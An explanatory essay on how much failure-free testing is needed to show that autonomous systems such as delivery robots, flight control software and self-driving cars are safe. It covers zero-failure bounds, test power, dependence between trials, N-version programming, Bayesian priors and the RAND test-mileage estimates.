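# How much testing it takes to show that an autonomous system is safe, and how its failures are told apart from those of its surroundings

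## What a test of an unpredictable system can show

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions, with little human intervention, in surroundings that nobody fully controls. Examples include self-driving cars, collision avoidance computers in aircraft, delivery robots and software agents built on language models. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, argue that such systems should take on safety-critical work only once people have "justified confidence" in their safe operation. Testing is one source of that confidence, but an unchanged system acting in an uncertain world can pass a test today and fail the same test tomorrow. A single pass therefore shows very little, and a claim of safety has to be a probability based on a great many trials.

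Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether the system under test (the software or machine whose safety is in question, excluding everything it interacts with) meets its specification, and validation checks whether it is fit for its real use. A delivery robot specified to "stop for any obstacle taller than 40 centimetres" can pass verification and still run over a sleeping dog. Only validation would find this mistake, because it is in the specification itself. Writers do not keep the two words strictly apart. Leahy and colleagues use "verification" for the whole process of establishing confidence, while *Autonomics* (2019) sets the formal verification of system models beside validation against users' "tacit needs and expectations".

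Verification can mean mathematical proof. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) names the control module of an autonomous system as a candidate for such proof, but adds that where a neural network handles perception, verification "would necessarily be statistical". Nobody can describe mathematically how every child in a raincoat will appear to a camera, so testers have to run the system many times and count its failures.

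### A robot at the kerb

A delivery robot might need four seconds to cross a road while a car 60 metres away approaches at 12 metres per second. The robot crosses if its sensor puts the car at 60 metres or more, and otherwise waits. Because the sensor is slightly noisy, it reads high half the time and low half the time. If the robot crosses, the car normally arrives after five seconds, when the road is clear. But suppose one driver in fifty speeds up, to an average of 16 metres per second. That car arrives after 3.75 seconds and hits the robot if it is crossing. An attempt therefore ends in a collision with probability 1/2 × 1/50, or once in a hundred, even though the starting position and the rule are the same every time.

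The collision rate also depends on the robot's behaviour. If its rule required a reading of 70 metres, and the sensor overshot by ten metres only once in a hundred readings, the rate would drop to one in 5,000 with the same drivers on the same road.

Mathematicians call this behaviour stochastic dynamics: the next state is a draw from a probability distribution, so identical starts can end differently. Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, write it as

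x(t+1) = f( x(t), u(t), v(t) )

where x is the state (where the robot and the car are), u is the action, and v is the noise that pushes the state about. Sensor noise enters separately, through what the robot observes and hence through the action it chooses. Anything random that the system does not choose, whether a sensor error or a driver's impatience, is a disturbance. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) shows why the term is useful. Once a simulator has a value for every disturbance, it can compute the whole course of events, and the failure rate is the total probability of all the courses that end in failure. For a realistic system nobody can add up that total exactly, so testers estimate it from runs.

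Software can be given a failure rate because its users run into its faults unpredictably. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a program as containing a finite number of faults, and chance determines when a situation that triggers one of them arises. This account is compatible with the objection of some engineers that software does not fail at random. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, classes software failures as systematic, as *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) points out without endorsing the distinction between systematic and random failures.

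### How many trials without a failure

Let p be the failure rate, here the probability of a collision per attempt. One attempt goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has watched n attempts without a collision can rule out high values of p, because they would have made such a clean run very unlikely. How unlikely is a matter of choice. The tester picks a confidence level C, commonly 95%, and looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had a probability of only 1 − C:

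(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

Solving for p gives the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the clean run at that confidence level:

p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

Solving for n gives the number of trials needed, n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Small tests support only weak claims. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) calculates in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* that twelve trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 22%.

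Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6, which means about 50% more trials, whereas showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. Flight control software is required to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and by the formula, showing this takes three billion hours of testing. The research institute RAND used the same reasoning to work out test mileages for self-driving cars.

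Testing can show that a system meets a more modest target. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear plant whose operator wanted to show that the software for shutting down the reactor failed on fewer than one demand in a thousand. The target could be this modest because the plant had other defences if the software failed. The plan was to test the software on 5,000 realistic simulated demands, with no failure allowed. For 99% confidence, 4,603 demands without a failure would have been enough.

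A failure during the test does not make the claim impossible, but it does raise the price. The tester now needs the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer to be no more than 1 − C. For one failure the condition is

(1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) = 1 − C

and each further failure adds another term of the binomial distribution. Lefringhausen and colleagues use the general version, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to certify controllers that break a constraint in some of their simulated runs. The totals rise as follows; the right-hand column is the reactor's target, from Littlewood and Wright's calculations.

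| Failures seen | Trials for a rate below 1%, at 95% confidence | Trials for a rate below 0.1%, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 4,603 |
| 1 | 473 | 6,636 |
| 2 | 628 | 8,403 |

The tester has to choose the row before starting. Someone who plans 299 crossings but extends the test to 473 after seeing one collision will pass a robot with a 1% collision rate about 7.6% of the time, not 5%. Repeating the whole test is worse. Littlewood and Wright note that any system, however bad, will eventually pass if it can retake the same test often enough. With the 299-trial test, a robot at the 1% limit has an even chance of passing at least once in fourteen attempts. Lefringhausen and colleagues handle this by dividing the permitted error among the attempts. With five attempts and an overall confidence of 95%, each attempt has to meet 99% confidence, which takes 459 trials without a collision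 instead of 299.

### Two ways for a test to be wrong

A test can pass a system that is too dangerous, which is false acceptance, or fail one that is safe enough, which is false rejection. The confidence level limits only the probability of false acceptance. A robot whose true collision rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 299 crossings without a collision. The power of a test is the probability that it passes a system that is safe enough, so the power of this test for this robot is 22%.

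More trials and a tolerance for a few failures increase the power. With one collision allowed in 473 crossings the same robot passes 32% of the time, and with two in 628 it passes 39% of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for planning a test with both errors in mind:

n ≥ ( z_r·√(p(1 − p)) + z_a·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) )² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the limit, p is the rate the builder believes the system achieves, and z_r and z_a are values from the normal distribution that correspond to the tolerated chances of false rejection and false acceptance. For the robot, with a 20% chance of false rejection and a 5% chance of false acceptance, n is about 1,990 crossings, and the test allows up to 12 of them to end in a collision. If a developer plans only the 299 trials given by the zero-failure formula, the system will probably fail the test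 unless it is far better than the limit.

The derivation of a 95% confidence level shows only that software worse than the bound has no more than a 5% chance of passing all the tests, as Salako and Zhao (2022) correctly state in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. This is different from the probability that software is worse than the bound given that it has passed. Ladkin describes 95% confidence as a "more than 19-in-20" chance that the software has the property in question, and many engineers would put it the same way, but the derivation doesn't support that reading.

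The gap between them can be large. Suppose a company puts 1,000 robot designs through the 299-crossing test. Of these, 900 are bad and collide once in a hundred crossings, while 100 are good and collide once in a thousand. About 45 of the bad designs will pass, along with 74 of the good ones, so nearly four in ten of the designs that pass are bad. At a more careful company, with 900 good designs and 100 bad ones, fewer than one in a hundred of the designs that pass would be bad. Yet the designs that pass have the same clean record on the same test at both companies, with the same 95% confidence.

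To calculate the probability that a system is safe, an assessor has to supply a belief about it from before the test. This is the Bayesian approach. Littlewood and Wright start from a uniform prior, in which every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and arrive at 4,602 demands without a failure for the reactor, one fewer than the classical answer. The agreement is reassuring only to someone who shares the prior, which gives odds of 999 to 1 that the software is worse than its target. Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating a passed test as proof that the failure rate is one in a thousand. The remaining 1% of doubt covers every rate from there up to certain failure, so the bound alone can't be used to forecast how the system will perform over a year. Starting from a version of complete ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that has run for t hours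 without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. An assessor who wants much better odds has to start with a prior that already makes the system likely to be reliable, and has to justify that prior with something other than the test.

### What the trial count takes for granted

The formula (1 − p)^n holds only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same throughout, and each situation comes up as often in testing as it will in real use.

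Trials are not independent when failures cluster. If low sun blinds the robot's sensor, it will probably blind it again on the next crossing, and 299 crossings on one overcast morning are closer to a single trial than to 299. Salako and Zhao model this with λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. When λ equals p, the probability of failure on any one trial, the trials are independent. If λ is 0.9 for a robot that fails 1% of the time, its chance of a clean run of 299 rises from 5% to 73%, and the tester would need nearly 3,000 crossings to be as sure as before. At λ = 1 the system either always works or never does, so trials after the first add no information. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", and they recommend including doubts about independence in the calculation. The assumption was fairly safe for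 the reactor, since real demands come far apart and the system restarts in between. But a restart does not guarantee independence. Ladkin passes on a colleague's observation that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, as a seed for random numbers, so some data from the last run carries over into the next.

Every software update breaks the assumption that the system is unchanged. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that test cases written for one version may be useless for the next, and that a system that keeps learning in service changes even without an update. Repairs are the hardest case. Once engineers have fixed a fault, Littlewood and Wright count the earlier trials towards the new test, but the number of further demands required depends on when the failure came. The reactor software would need 6,634 further demands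 without failure if it had failed on the first demand, 5,635 if it had failed on the 1,000th, and only 2,033 if it had failed on the 4,602nd. They acknowledge that this is generous because it assumes the repair does no harm. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that only a long further run without failure can show that a fix has not made it worse.

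A system's operational profile is the mix of situations it will meet in real use. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs and is sold with a promise of 90% accuracy. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% and passes it. A colleague who picks 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86% and rejects it. In Germany, where there are about three dogs to every four cats, the figure would be 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, and either could have reached the right answer by weighting the results to match the real proportions. Weighting cannot correct for a situation that the test left out altogether. Ladkin describes critical software that stops doing its job when one particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. If that combination never occurs in the operating records but occasionally occurs at a new customer's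 site, the software will fail there even if the records show no failures.

Finally, someone has to notice every failure and decide whether it counts against the system. In the collision on the road, the driver sped up, the sensor read high and the robot started to cross. Attribution means deciding whether the cause was the system under test, another party, the test itself or chance. Later sections describe three ways to do this. The first is to apply a rule of conduct written before any accident, which attributes the collision to the driver if the robot left the prescribed gap. The second is to compare the robot with a competent agent, which may give a different answer. If an attentive human courier at the same kerb would have seen the car speeding up and stayed put, the failure is the robot's, even though it broke no rule. The third is to compare failure rates without deciding who caused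 any single collision. Testers compare the robot's collisions per thousand crossings with those of human couriers on the same roads, where hurried drivers endanger both alike, but they need enough crossings to estimate two failure rates precisely instead of one.

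## Flight control software and one failure in a billion hours

On a fly-by-wire airliner, software turns the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces, and a fault in it can bring the aircraft down. The safety target for equipment this critical is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini take this figure from a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular and find it reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about nine hours a day for 30 years, a system that just meets the target has about a one in ten chance of causing at least one catastrophe. An airliner carries many such systems, and if each just met a target ten times looser, each could be expected to cause about one catastrophe in the fleet. Less serious failures have looser limits. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt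 Model Performance*, gives 10⁻³ per flight hour for a "minor" failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload.

The official target leaves out software faults. Littlewood and Strigini object that if the target comes from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it has to cover failures from every cause, including design mistakes. Someone would then have to show that the software meets it.

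### The length of the test

The three billion failure-free hours that the zero-failure bound requires would take about 340,000 years on one computer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate test durations for a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once every 10¹⁰ hours. Testing n copies at once divides the expected wait for the first failure by n.

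| Copies tested in parallel | Expected length of the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. A test that stops at the first failure also gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a reliable estimate would take an even longer test.

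Running the software faster than real time shortens testing only if the program normally has little to do. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program acted only once a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test would shrink to 1.3 years. But a flight control program must read its inputs at least ten times a second, which gives it 360,000 chances to fail on a ten-hour flight.

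Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that testers can now simulate very long periods of operation. The doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are reliable. A billion simulated hours without a recorded failure prove little if there is one chance in a hundred that the checking program can't recognise the failure that matters.

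### Repairing faults until the program is good enough

Engineers repair a program as they test it, so counting its early failures overestimates how often it fails now. A reliability growth model uses the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate the current failure rate and forecast the effect of further repairs. Littlewood and Strigini consider such forecasts accurate in many cases, provided the reliability target is modest.

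Butler and Finelli tried the method on data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. In the trend they fitted to these data, each repair divides the failure probability by about four. At ten inputs a second, the target for a ten-hour flight is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the program would reach on this trend once engineers had removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates depend on the trend continuing for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

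The same diminishing returns appear in Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Testing first reveals the faults that cause frequent failures. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less, until eventually a repair is as likely to make the program worse as better. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

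### Three programs and a vote

Aircraft designers guard against broken hardware by installing several computers and having them vote. N-version programming applies this idea to software by having separate teams write programs to the same specification. The majority overrules a program that gives a wrong answer.

Suppose each of three programs has a probability p = 10⁻⁶ of failing on a given execution. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same execution is about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution per second, the voting system fails about once in 100 million hours, while each program alone would fail about once in 280 hours. Testers could measure the individual failure rates in a reasonable time, so the claim depends entirely on independence. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything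 from zero to about one in a hundred. The redundant sensors of self-driving cars raise the same problem.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 such versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of them. Two versions failing independently at that rate would both fail on about one input in two million. The versions failed together so much more often that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

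Littlewood and Strigini give two explanations for such results. Different teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others, which causes joint failures even when the teams have nothing in common. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard, and every program has a 70% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. Each program then fails on 0.07% of inputs, as in the experiment, but two of them fail together on 0.049%, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

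Other researchers questioned the credibility of these experiments, and a debate followed. Butler and Finelli point out that further experiments confirmed Knight and Leveson's conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini interpret the evidence as showing that several versions together are more reliable than one, but by much less than if the versions failed independently.

Settling the dispute would not have helped aircraft designers much, because an experiment can count joint failures only in programs that fail fairly often. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. To be safe, the engineer would have to measure the joint failure rate directly,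 which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian reasoning to combine test results with other reasons for trusting the software, and to find out how much each contributes.

Let λ be the failure rate per hour. If it stays constant, the probability of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). An assessor with no idea what λ is might begin by treating every value as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem weights each value by e^(−λt₀), the probability of such a clean run at that rate. The assessor's belief about λ now has the density t₀·e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over this belief gives

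P(no failure for another t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀·e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where the integral runs over all λ from zero upwards. When t equals t₀, the answer is one half. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure therefore require a billion hours of testing.

An assessor with some prior knowledge can represent it by a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which changes the result to

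P(no failure for another t hours) = ( (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t) )^a

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 reproduces the case of ignorance. With a = 1, b is the number of hours without failure that the assessor credits to the program before the test begins. If the target is even odds of lasting a million hours, and there is time for only 1,000 hours of testing, b has to be 999,000, which means the assessor must have believed almost the whole claim before the test began.

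A developer's track record can't justify a belief that strong. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a one in twelve chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it treats the new project as similar to the old ones, and no one can measure how similar an automatic landing system is to a fly-by-wire system. There is also little evidence that the earlier projects succeeded, since success here means meeting an extreme reliability target. A good track record and a long test without failures together support a stronger claim than either alone, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

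### Evidence that there are no faults

In practice, certification avoids these calculations. DO-178, the industry's guidance for airborne software, concluded that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so it set no numerical requirement for them. Developers instead work to a development assurance level. As Pai explains, the worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the process for finding and correcting errors has to be.

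This approach has a logical basis. Butler and Finelli themselves say that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and because software doesn't wear out, a correct program stays correct however long it runs. If reviews, tests and mathematical proof can show that a program has no faults, nobody needs to measure how often it fails.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini summed up the official position as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could demonstrate it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". In their retrospective they concede that people called this a caricature. They are also more specific about evidence from good practice, saying that it supports a "probability of perfection", the probability that the program contains no faults, but not any particular failure rate above zero.

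In the fleet example, an assessor who is 90% sure that the software has no faults can promise at least a 90% chance of 30 years without a catastrophe from that software, which is as good as the 10⁻⁹ target gives. But there is still a 10% chance that the software has faults. If a faulty program would fail once in 10,000 hours, the overall probability of a failure in the next hour is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the target. If the software were faulty, crashes would start early and continue until someone grounded the fleet. So the assessor also needs evidence that limits the failure rate of a faulty program. Conservative Bayesian inference, which the section on self-driving cars covers, is one way to combine that evidence with the assessor's confidence that there are no faults.

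The 90% needs support, and this is the weakest part of the reply from practice. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" in 2011 that engineers who use IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its recommended practices shows about a system's dependability. No one was collecting statistics on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false, either. A proof can contain errors, and even a correct one applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real aircraft.

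Some defenders of DO-178 argue that certification should stay as it is because a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour can't be demonstrated. Other engineers reject failure probabilities for software but want better practices. Littlewood and Strigini answer that choosing between these positions means asking which practices are more likely to produce systems that rarely cause accidents, which is a question about probability. They don't deny that very reliable software exists. Telephone switches in the Bell system reportedly kept to their limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence of their reliability came from running a great many of them, and a new flight control program has no such record when the aircraft first carries passengers.

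### Proving most of the program and sampling the rest

Developers can also combine proof with testing. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, use a solver to prove that a program behaves correctly on as many of its inputs as possible, then test only the rest.

Ray and Thakkar illustrate their tool, DiSE, with a small safety monitor that receives a number, usually a low one. The solver proves in one step that every number below 50 leads to the right output, which covers 99.43% of the inputs the monitor will receive. Only the other inputs can trigger the fault, and the program's arithmetic for those is too hard for the solver. Ordinary random testing would pick an input from this group about once in 176 runs, so DiSE draws all its remaining test inputs from that group.

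If the unproved region has probability w, the failure rate of the whole program is w times the rate inside it, so the number of runs needed falls in proportion to w. For a limit of one failure in a billion runs, a w of one in a thousand cuts the three billion clean runs to three million, and a w of one in a million cuts them to 3,000.

A flight control program that runs ten times a second must fail in at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its runs to achieve a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about 10¹⁴ runs. If a solver could verify all but a millionth of the inputs, about 10⁸ runs would be enough, and at a tenth of a second each they would take about four months.

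That would get around Butler and Finelli's argument, but so far it is only a calculation. Ray and Thakkar's experiments deal with much larger failure rates. In one of them, DiSE needed about 520 runs to decide whether a program met a reliability limit, while plain sampling had not decided the closest cases after 200,000 runs. Of 601 programs in a public collection of test programs, 126 were suitable, and others were excluded for reasons including pointers, floating-point numbers and loops that ran too long. DiSE computed the exact failure rate for 59 of the 126, against 51 for a method that used only symbolic reasoning, but on the typical program plain sampling gave a narrower margin of error than DiSE did.

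The calculation also assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each input occurs in service. If the tester believes that inputs from the unproved region occur once in a million runs, but they actually occur once in a thousand, the bound on the failure rate is a thousand times too low.

### Components that learn from examples

Nobody can plausibly claim that a neural network has no faults. A trained network always gives the same answer to the same input, but some of those answers will be wrong. Its failure rate is the probability of meeting an input that it gets wrong. Pai therefore expects regulators to demand both a rigorous process and numerical targets for machine-learned components, although current guidance doesn't explain how to derive the targets.

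Pai works through a camera system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are watching for signs anyway, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An analysis of how the system can fail allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. He halves this because an average flight passes two signs, which gives a limit of one miss in 5,000 encounters. By the zero-failure bound, showing that the system meets this limit takes about 15,000 encounters without a miss, which a developer can arrange. The limit for a catastrophic failure is a million times lower than for a minor one.

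A draft standard from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) stays well below that level. It covers only components that have stopped learning, and only up to assurance level C. Levels B and A are for functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a set of draft specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

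EASA (2026) acknowledges that written requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves, which weakens the usual method of checking software against its requirements. The agency asks for evidence that the system works within its declared operating conditions, that the training data represent those conditions, and that operators will notice if performance declines. In June 2026 it released a further guidance paper for consultation. EASA says the paper also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "Level 3" systems, which may operate with little or no human intervention.

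Designers can also arrange a system so that no single component has to be extremely reliable, as in the camera system, where the pilots are the main safeguard. The British nuclear industry did this with conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

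## Self-driving cars and the RAND estimate of test miles

Unlike new flight control software, self-driving cars have a benchmark, the death rate with human drivers. In 2013 Americans drove nearly three trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, this is one death in about 3.7 million hours, a target some 270 times looser than the one for critical aircraft systems. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they match the human rate.

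Google's fleet of 55 test cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles and had been in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. Nobody had died, but human drivers would also have had about a 99% chance of driving that far without a death. The project later became Waymo, which has since driven many times as many miles.

### From deaths to miles

The shortest possible test is a run of miles without a death. If each mile counts as one trial, the zero-failure formula n ≈ 3/p gives 275 million miles for p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ at 95% confidence. In Kalra and Paddock's example, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 50% confidence level that carmakers sometimes use for individual components, the distance falls to about 64 million miles. But even a car 20% safer than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of driving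 275 million miles without a death.

A tester who expects some deaths can try to estimate the death rate instead of only putting a limit on it. If x deaths occur, chance alone makes the count vary by about √x, so at 95% confidence the margin of error is 1.96/√x of the estimate. To get the margin down to δ, the test needs

x = (1.96 / δ)² deaths, or n = x / λ miles

where λ is the death rate per mile. A margin of 20% takes 96 deaths. At the human rate that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the 100 cars.

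Policymakers mostly want to know whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose their death rate is lower than the human rate H by a fraction A, so that λ = (1 − A)·H. To detect the difference, the cars have to drive

n = λ · ( (z_a + z_r) / (H − λ) )²

miles, where z_a and z_r again stand for the tolerated chances of false acceptance and false rejection. Kalra and Paddock assume a 20% improvement and 95% confidence, which makes z_a 1.645. If the tester ignores false rejection and sets z_r to zero, the answer is about 5 billion miles, or 225 years. A car that really is 20% safer then has only an even chance of passing. Raising the power to 80% makes z_r 0.842 and the distance 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet more than 500 years. For a 5% improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, has its own figure of thirty billion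 miles, which the next section explains.

Kalra and Paddock repeat the calculations for injuries and crashes.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures, at 95% confidence | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
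| Rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below the human one, at 95% confidence and 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so the same number of events occurs in about a seventieth of the distance. But a test can be as short as a few million miles only if no failures occur, and a real fleet is unlikely to drive that far without an injury or a crash.

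Safer cars are harder to measure because their deaths are rarer. If a car's death rate is a tenth of the human one, it has to drive ten times as far to record 96 deaths, which means 88 billion miles. Showing only that such a car is safer than human drivers is easier, because the gap is so wide. A car with no deaths reaches 95% confidence after 275 million miles, and this one has a 74% chance of driving that far without a death. Kalra and Paddock's last formula gives only 70 million miles, less than even a perfect record requires, because it relies on an approximation that needs about 30 deaths to be accurate.

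### What the mileage figures assume

These calculations treat the human rate as known exactly, but Kalra and Paddock give several reasons why it is uncertain. A single year's deaths are only a sample, and people fail to report many injuries and crashes. Estimates corrected for underreporting are 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A car with 90 injuries per 100 million miles would be worse than human drivers on the reported figures but better on the corrected ones. The human rate also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car 20% safer than the drivers of 1994 would have been more dangerous than the drivers of 2013. A test that allowed for all this would need even more miles.

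The benchmark covers all roads and all weather, but a company may test where driving is easy. Suppose it tests only on roads where human drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as the national average. A car that is only as safe as human drivers on those roads has a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, instead of the intended 5%. The formulas still work for cars that drive only in certain conditions, but the benchmark has to come from the same conditions.

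The formulas also assume that the car stays the same throughout the test, but developers keep updating its software. Some researchers have tracked progress by counting disengagements, when a safety driver takes over from the car. These are far more common than crashes, and their rate has tended to fall. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider the trend useful for planning road tests but not for judging safety. Safety drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a danger that passes without harm. As the software improves, they may also come to trust it too much and intervene too late, so disengagements would fall partly because supervision had got worse. Even a real trend is weak evidence about the safety of the latest update, which may have made the car more dangerous.

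### Starting from what the assessor already believes

Zhao and colleagues also look for a way to take into account the evidence that an assessor has before the road test begins. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible death rate. Few assessors could justify one, and the result depends heavily on it when a test produces no deaths. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the few beliefs that the assessor can defend, and uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

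In their example, the assessor states two beliefs about X, the death rate per mile:

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ p_l) = 1

The first is a degree of confidence θ that the car has met its design goal ε, a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers. The second is that the rate can't be lower than p_l, here 10⁻¹⁵, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. Confidence in the design goal could come from simulation, from experience with similar systems, or from a backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. A simple backup might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods.

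Infinitely many priors fit these two beliefs. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident, after n miles without a death, that the death rate is below the required limit p. If θ is 90%, there is a 10% doubt to place somewhere above ε. At a high death rate it would do little harm, because a clean run would soon rule that rate out. It does the most harm just above p, where the car fails the requirement but is as likely as possible to produce a clean run. The 90% does the least good at ε itself, the highest rate it allows. So the least favourable prior has only two points, and Bayes' theorem gives

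confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n ]

Setting this equal to the required confidence C and solving for n gives, very nearly,

n = ln( C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ) ) / (p − ε)

For 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, an assessor who starts with θ = 0.9 needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with θ = 0.1 needs 476 million. One who starts with even odds (θ = 0.5) needs 273 million, almost the same as the RAND figure.

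Most of the reduction in test miles comes from the prior. The 69 million miles only have to raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who was 95% sure at the start wouldn't have to test the car at all. The prior is also a very strong belief, since showing by driving alone that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27 billion miles without a death. So the method shortens the road test only for a developer who has good evidence from elsewhere, and Zhao and colleagues say more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs. No amount of driving without a death can justify a limit below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about how much safer than its goal the car might be.

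The method is easier to use when the target is modest. A farm vehicle might have a design goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a required limit of one in 1,000. With θ = 0.9, the formula requires about 830 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under the zero-failure bound.

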